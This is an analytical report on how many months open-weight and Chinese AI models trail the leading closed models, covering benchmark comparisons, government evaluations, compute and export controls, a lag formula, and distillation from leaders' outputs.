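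The paper compared R1 with o1. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives three of the results.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

These scores are effectively tied. The 0.6-point margin on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, is less than a fifth of one problem, and the margin on SWE-bench Verified is one or two problems out of 500. State of AI adds that o1 stayed ahead on other tests.

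R1 did less well on tests DeepSeek had not picked. On WeirdML, it was the first really capable open reasoning model, but neither it nor any other open-weight model had caught up with o1-preview by August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview's release. On the reasoning tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and an updated R1 closed that gap at the end of May 2025.

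There are at least three answers to how long DeepSeek took to match OpenAI. If R1 equalled the full o1, as its own scores suggest, the delay was five weeks from OpenAI's release of that model to developers. If R1 equalled only o1-preview, the delay was a little over four months, the figure people usually quote. If the May update was the first real match, the delay from o1-preview was eight and a half months.

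The cost of V3 caused even more confusion. DeepSeek put it at about $5.6 million, calculated by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers the final training run. DeepSeek said at the time that it left out earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries. The further training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, by DeepSeek's later account. Comparing $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending in total makes DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than it was.

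Computing power allows a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the May version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴. It estimates 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose two versions scored just below and just above V3 on the ECI. DeepSeek therefore trained a similar model with about an eighth of the computing. Epoch AI's data give no estimate for o1, so they don't allow the same comparison for R1. R1 was cheap to use, however. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its work on the subject, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

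Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that good models would no longer need so many chips. Cloutier and colleagues point out that AI infrastructure stocks soon recovered, and they think almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, his administration told a small government office to start testing Chinese models and publishing the results.

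### The American government's tests

That office was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025, NIST reported in its first evaluation of DeepSeek that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American models. Two months later, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

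CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's method comes from school testing and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI then rescales the results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance of solving a task that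 V4 Pro would solve half the time.

Some of the individual results explain how DeepSeek and CAISI could disagree so much.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
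| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on mathematics, science and software repair, but 14 to 17 points behind on the other three tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used, so DeepSeek could not easily have prepared for either. The hacking challenges are public, however, so secrecy cannot explain the whole gap. They are also hard, whereas all three models get nearly full marks in mathematics and science.

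CAISI is not neutral, since its job includes helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it committed to its tests in advance, ran V4 Pro on chips it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and placed it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

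The tests changed between the two estimates, so the fall from eight months to six does not necessarily show fast progress. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract puzzles, one of the areas where V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

### Why the estimates disagree

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months. For each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the analysis identified the first closed model with the same score. For V4 Pro, that was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. The gap was the smallest of any model in the analysis.

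The largest gap in the same record was DeepSeek-V3's, at 9.8 months. In Epoch AI's October 2025 figures, the first closed model to score as high as V3 was o1-preview, which was only three and a half months older. This time the Intelligence Index gives the longer lag. The version yaroslavvb used consists of tests that are hard for 2026 models. Models from a few years earlier score so low on it that their order becomes unreliable, as yaroslavvb warns. Cloutier and colleagues avoid this problem by using different tests for each period, but they have to choose which tests to use.

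How an analyst treats near-ties matters almost as much. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model, allowing for error in the scores. It randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule produced the average of four months. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

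Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, the highest of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, was the first closed model to score higher. The score gap depends even more on the date of comparison. Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind OpenAI's best model at release and almost 8 points behind three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

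Across 17 benchmarks in mid-2026, the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model reaching it. The obvious explanation for the difference is that makers of open-weight models tune them harder for public tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, says mild tuning of this kind is standard across the industry, and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It argues that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because those scores affect its share price. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose about ninefold by July.

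Private tests can be biased too, in ways that exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese model through another host rather than its developer, and faulty settings there can lower its score. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. But CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, checked its setup and still measured an eight-month lag, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference between public and private tests.

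Models missing from the data can make the lag look larger or smaller than it was. In October 2025 the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May version of R1, at 139.6, more than 10 points below GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because nobody had tested newer open models enough to score them. By May 2026 Epoch AI had raised R1's score to 142.2 and had scored a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 at 145.8. On the later figures, GPT-5's lead in October 2025 was about 4 points.

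Developers of closed models also wait between finishing training and releasing a model. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Open-weight developers matched it with Llama 3.1-405B almost two years after that training ended, though part of that time went to preparing Llama for release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that at most 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos class of models and the release of Claude Fable 5. They argue that such delays have long existed and have not grown, so the delays cannot explain why followers now appear to catch up faster.

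### Hacking

Several groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately, because an open-weight model that is good at attacking computers cannot be recalled. Their estimates agree more closely than those for general capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models on the institute's internal tests. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6.

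Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released a month later, was stronger but still well behind the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. A benchmark that recorded only the first success would have shown Kimi K3 as having caught up. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

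Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, on the set of coding, research and office tasks that Cloutier and colleagues put together. They still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are a poor measure of real work.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the parameters for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) took this as a sign that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on the American frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven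 months earlier. Despite this lag, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The main estimates since 2023 are these.

| Source | Period or model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
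| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | five fields, some tests private | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | four fields, one test private | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 |

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. That time roughly halved from one era to the next. Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months, R1's May update caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. In their account, a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did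 and close the gap, until the next discovery.

The trend rests on only three data points, and the last one depends on which model is taken as the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so with that model as the start, the latest fall is from 8.5 months to 6, well short of a halving. Their method also measures how long a particular model's lead lasts, and leading developers release new models in the meantime. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

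On the 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both the public and the private ones. Epoch AI's average also rose, from 3.5 months to 4, but that is not good evidence of growth, because the 90% confidence interval on the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months and the two studies used different methods. The earlier study averaged over the capability levels that open-weight models had already reached, so it left out any lead that they had not yet closed. The later one averaged the lag over days, and that lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

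The evidence that China has already caught up is weaker. State of AI reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed. But in that edition's Arena ratings, Anthropic's best model was 54 points above Alibaba's, so it should win about 58% of votes against it, even with many easy questions. Chinese models had reached the Arena's top five but had not taken and held first place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another, while Chinese and open-weight developers have followed closely without passing the leaders on the broad indexes. Their record is therefore much weaker evidence that a leader cannot pull away.

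By nearly every measure, the lag fell a great deal between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has probably been roughly steady at about four to eight months, with a dip whenever a strong Chinese model came out. British and American government testers saw it fall in the first half of 2026. That fall may be real, but Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months gives no sign that it continued.

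## Why could competitors catch up so quickly?

From 2022 to 2025, well-funded companies could catch up quickly because they could learn the methods, hire people who could apply them and pay for the many chips needed to train a model as good as the leaders'. Some also saved effort by training on the leaders' outputs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads vanish within months because AI is software and its capabilities "spread like wildfire", but that is true only of finished open-weight models.

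### How methods spread

Much of what a newcomer needed was public. Google published the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all language models. OpenAI published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer recipes reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and the newer data reduced it by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, a newcomer using only public methods and data needed about a 44th as much computing in 2025 as in 2019 to reach the same score. However, the models used only about three millionths of the training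 compute of DeepSeek-V3, so the gain for a large model could be quite different.

By 2023 the leading companies had become much more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that improvements now spread mainly through employees who changed companies. The best-known case is Anthropic, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei helped found in 2021, a year after they helped write OpenAI's paper on scaling laws.

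Sometimes a follower needs little more than the news that something works. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It easily won the field's main competition in late 2020, when DeepMind had described its design only in outline. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact architecture or how it was trained. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold reproduced much of the advance but was still well short of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On the competition's proteins, its predictions scored 80.3% for similarity to the real shapes, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about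 half as much computing to train.

OpenAI revealed little about its reasoning model o1, yet several companies had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch AI's rough guess is that o1 took ten times as much computing to train as DeepSeek's R1. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

If that rumour is true, Anthropic still took much longer to get the full benefit. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the reasoning speed-up arriving a year late, though many people credit it to AI agents that help write the company's code. There are too few scores to settle this. A long delay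 would make sense, however, because a company has to build its own practice tasks and software for large-scale reinforcement learning, and an announcement does not help much with that.

### Chips and money

Most frontier developers relied on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and cloud companies rented them out. A developer with money could therefore buy or rent much the same hardware as the leader. Google, which designs its own chips, was the main exception.

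Even Chinese developers depended on these suppliers, although American export controls barred them from buying the best chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects them to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Some of China's own chips also came from TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC failed to make basic checks and produced about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei through a proxy company. Together the dies had the computing power of about 1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at the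 equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Capital was plentiful as well. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Universities could not afford that, but large technology companies and start-ups with rich backers could. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the clearest example of a company that caught up by spending heavily. Its Grok 4 had matched OpenAI's o3 by July 2025, even though Ho thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Money was necessary but not sufficient, since Meta also spent heavily and fell behind.

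### Why falling costs did not remove the leaders

The cost of reaching a known level of capability also fell every year. Training a system to label 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues use a two-step model to explain how competitors catch up. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields more performance. Up to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months.

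These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more companies can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the companies with the largest budgets. Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $50 million and $100,000. As efficiency improves, the richest reaches a new capability first, the second reaches it later, and eventually the third does too. By then, the richest has moved on to newer capabilities. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect capabilities to spread widely while large investors go on discovering new ones first.

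When open-weight developers matched GPT-4, OpenAI was a few months from releasing o1-preview, so they had caught up with its existing model but not with the one it was about to release. Competitors can draw fully level on tasks with a ceiling, where the leaders have little room to improve. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves almost nothing to gain. Ceilings like this probably explain some of the near-ties on older benchmarks.

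In the simple version of the model, budgets stay constant and everyone has the same algorithms. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions. Both changes favour the leaders, who have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods secret.

### Computing power or secret methods?

Leaders may stay ahead through secret methods, in which case a single leak could end their advantage, or through computing power, which a rival has to buy for itself. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of each score came from computing power, progress shared by the whole field,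 the developer's own methods and the particular model.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)) for a score of y. Computing power contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer's methods +0.3 and model-specific factors −1.3. The study also found large differences in efficiency between companies, up to 61-fold, but mainly among smaller models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are too uncertain to show any advantage over small developers.

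There are two problems with applying this to the leading companies. First, these companies rarely disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates, including about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5. An overestimate would inflate the contribution of computing power and might partly explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient. Computing power still contributed the most when the researchers left out the most doubtful estimates, but this also removed large closed models. Second, they left out reasoning models, which accounted for most of the progress at the frontier after late 2024.

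*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides data that help with the second problem. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, tracked pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The gain came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

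McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). However, Anthropic's claim that training used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs covers only most of this year's Claude models. Vladimir_Nesov noted in a comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above that level.

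Kaplan also called computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies use most of their computing for experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas and find better algorithms. Much of a leader's advantage in methods therefore comes from its computing power, but if those methods leak, followers can learn them without having the chips used to find them.

### Ho's doubts about a tenfold gap

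In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's Ho asked whether companies with so much less to spend could make up the difference by being more efficient. A more efficient method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the richer companies, because equal gains would leave the gap unchanged.

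Ho first considered whether competitors could simply invent better methods. Most of the big ideas, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power, though DeepSeek has produced several original methods. Scarcity pushes a company to be efficient, and a risky idea is less expensive to try when the training run is small. But testing ideas takes computing power, and some of the best ones help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Rich companies can also hire better people. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power, the American salaries are about twice as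 high.

Copying the leaders' methods is a more promising explanation, but the leaders copy too. They read open-weight developers' papers, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they can't copy everything they need.

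Training on the leaders' outputs is the only approach that Ho thinks clearly favours poorer companies. Ho guesses that it lets them get several times as much from their computing power, but probably not ten times as much.

Ho admits that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change the conclusion. The part about invention is the weakest, since it rests on a handful of discoveries, some of which may not have needed much computing. But Ho concludes only that poorer companies probably can't compete for first place. They could still be close behind, and how close depends on how fast the frontier moves.

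### How many months is a tenfold gap?

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose the leader's computing power grows k-fold a year and its algorithms become a times as efficient each year. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of k × a a year. A follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the computing has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. It is therefore as far behind as the time the leader took to grow tenfold, which is

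lag = ln 10 / ln(k × a) years.

Training compute for the largest models doubled about every six months after 2010, according to Pilz and colleagues, which is about fourfold growth a year (k = 4). If a = 6, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the lag is 0.72 years, or about 9 months.

New algorithms may also reach the follower late. If they arrive d years after the leader starts to use them, the follower loses a further factor of a^d, and

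lag = (ln 10 + d ln a) / ln(k × a) years.

With a delay of six months (d = 0.5), this comes to about 12 months. The formula also works for other gaps in computing power, with the size of the gap in place of the 10.

| Follower's computing power | Lag with no delay | Lag with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 0 months | 3.4 months |
| A third of the leader's | 4.1 months | 7.5 months |
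| A tenth of the leader's | 8.7 months | 12.1 months |

The value of a is the least certain. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress made computing 7.5 times as effective between two periods about 20 months apart, which is a factor of roughly 3.4 per year. At that rate, the lags in the bottom row rise to 10.6 and 13.4 months.

The formula explains how Ho can be right about the tenfold gap while followers seem so close. The frontier grows more than tenfold in a year, so a company can be heavily outspent and still be less than a year behind. The top row resembles the race between closed developers in 2025, when the quickest rival usually matched OpenAI in three or four months. Nobody has measured d, though, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

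Open-weight and Chinese models have mostly been four to eight months behind since early 2025, which is less than the 9 to 12 months in the bottom row. If their developers had a tenth of the computing and got new algorithms six months late, they must have made up a factor of about three to eight in some other way. Training on the leaders' outputs, as Ho guesses they did, could account for much of that. But some of the difference between the observed and predicted lags may not be real. The American government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a lag of eight months, and private benchmarks gave eight to ten, close to what the formula predicts for a tenth of the computing and no delay. Leaders also hold back finished models, so release dates can make followers look closer than they are.

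### What could slow the followers down

The formula can be rewritten as lag = d + (ln 10 − d ln k) / ln(k × a). As a grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the lag approaches d. Faster improvement in algorithms therefore makes the lag depend less on the gap in computing power and more on how long the leader can keep its methods secret.

Companies have some new ways to keep their leads. One is to keep models secret, since rivals can't take inspiration from a model they haven't heard of. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in August, September and November 2026. The August model already had almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The latest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a lower loss than its public ones.

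Secrecy has not worked very well so far at keeping rivals from catching up. OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4 or o1, yet rivals matched both, o1 faster than GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed a little more by publishing their loss curves, to help the industry agree on when to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Rivals can learn from the curves that a better model is possible, though not how to build it.

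Computing power is harder to copy, and China has a serious shortage of it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate Horinger's power capacity, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

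One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but chip production shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that will probably run out this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

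China depends heavily on foreign chips, and the rented ones alone provide slightly more computing than Huawei will produce in 2026. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of model outputs all at once. China's lag could grow to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Policy could also loosen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

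Ho suspects that the lag has been fairly stable because the overall gap in computing has not changed much. If the leader's computing grows k-fold a year and the follower's only m-fold, the lag grows each year by ln(k/m) / ln(k × a) years. With k = 4, a = 6 and a follower whose computing doubles each year, the lag grows by 2.6 months a year, so a six-month lag becomes nine months in a little over a year. If the follower got no new computing at all, it would fall about five months further behind each year. Chip controls therefore take years to produce a large lead, unless progress also speeds up.

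Export controls also do little to prevent any single training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30–40% of that speed, the chips at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in five to seven weeks, if Huawei could keep them all working together. That is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. But a Chinese company would lack Anthropic's training recipe and the chips to run the many experiments needed to find one as good.

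## How much of the catching up relied on the leaders' own models?

A company that lacks the leaders' chips and training recipe can still train its own model on the outputs of theirs, a practice called distillation. This is the most disputed explanation for the short lag of Chinese developers. American companies and security agencies accuse those developers of distilling on an enormous scale and in breach of the terms of service. If the followers owe most of their progress to distillation, narrow gaps are weaker evidence against a single winner, because that progress depended on access to the leaders' models, which the leaders could perhaps cut off.

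### How distillation works

A follower starts by choosing prompts, such as programming tasks that its own model often gets wrong. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers and any step-by-step reasoning it can get. Next it filters the answers, for example by running each program and discarding those that fail. Finally it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call this last step supervised fine-tuning.

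In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training minimises −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all possible tokens. The looser version gives the student less information because it uses only the token y that the teacher wrote, and training minimises −log q(y). Customers of a commercial model have to use the looser version because the model's developer does not reveal the necessary probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

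### From copying style to copying ability

Alpaca made training one model on another's answers famous in March 2023. Researchers at Stanford trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and the result behaved much like OpenAI's model in ordinary use. Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested several models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but on tests of ability they were hardly better than before the training, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style.

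DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model R1 to generate training examples for other models, including four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. According to Epoch AI, there were 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
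|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1, which has 671 billion total parameters. The smallest scored little more than a third as high as R1 on AIME, but it did much better on MATH, whose problems are easier. No student matched R1 on any of the three tests, but they were all much smaller. A follower training a model as large as the teacher would not have the same size limit.

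*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the small models did better when trained on R1's examples than when DeepSeek applied the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model. It describes the training on examples as supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI's Ho thought the small models had access to R1's probabilities, which would have made the result a poor guide to what outsiders can do. If DeepSeek used only R1's text, a customer who could see another model's reasoning could do the same.

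These results are compatible with the findings of Gudibande and colleagues, who also saw gains on tasks that the training data covered well. R1's examples covered mathematics and science at length and included the reasoning as well as the answers. The student models were also better before this training than the models available in 2023.

### How much computing does it save?

Ho estimated the savings from the R1 experiment as the extra pretraining an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores. The estimate was several times as much pretraining for GPQA and orders of magnitude more for MATH. This large difference suggests that the gains depend heavily on what the examples cover, so neither figure applies to a model's general ability.

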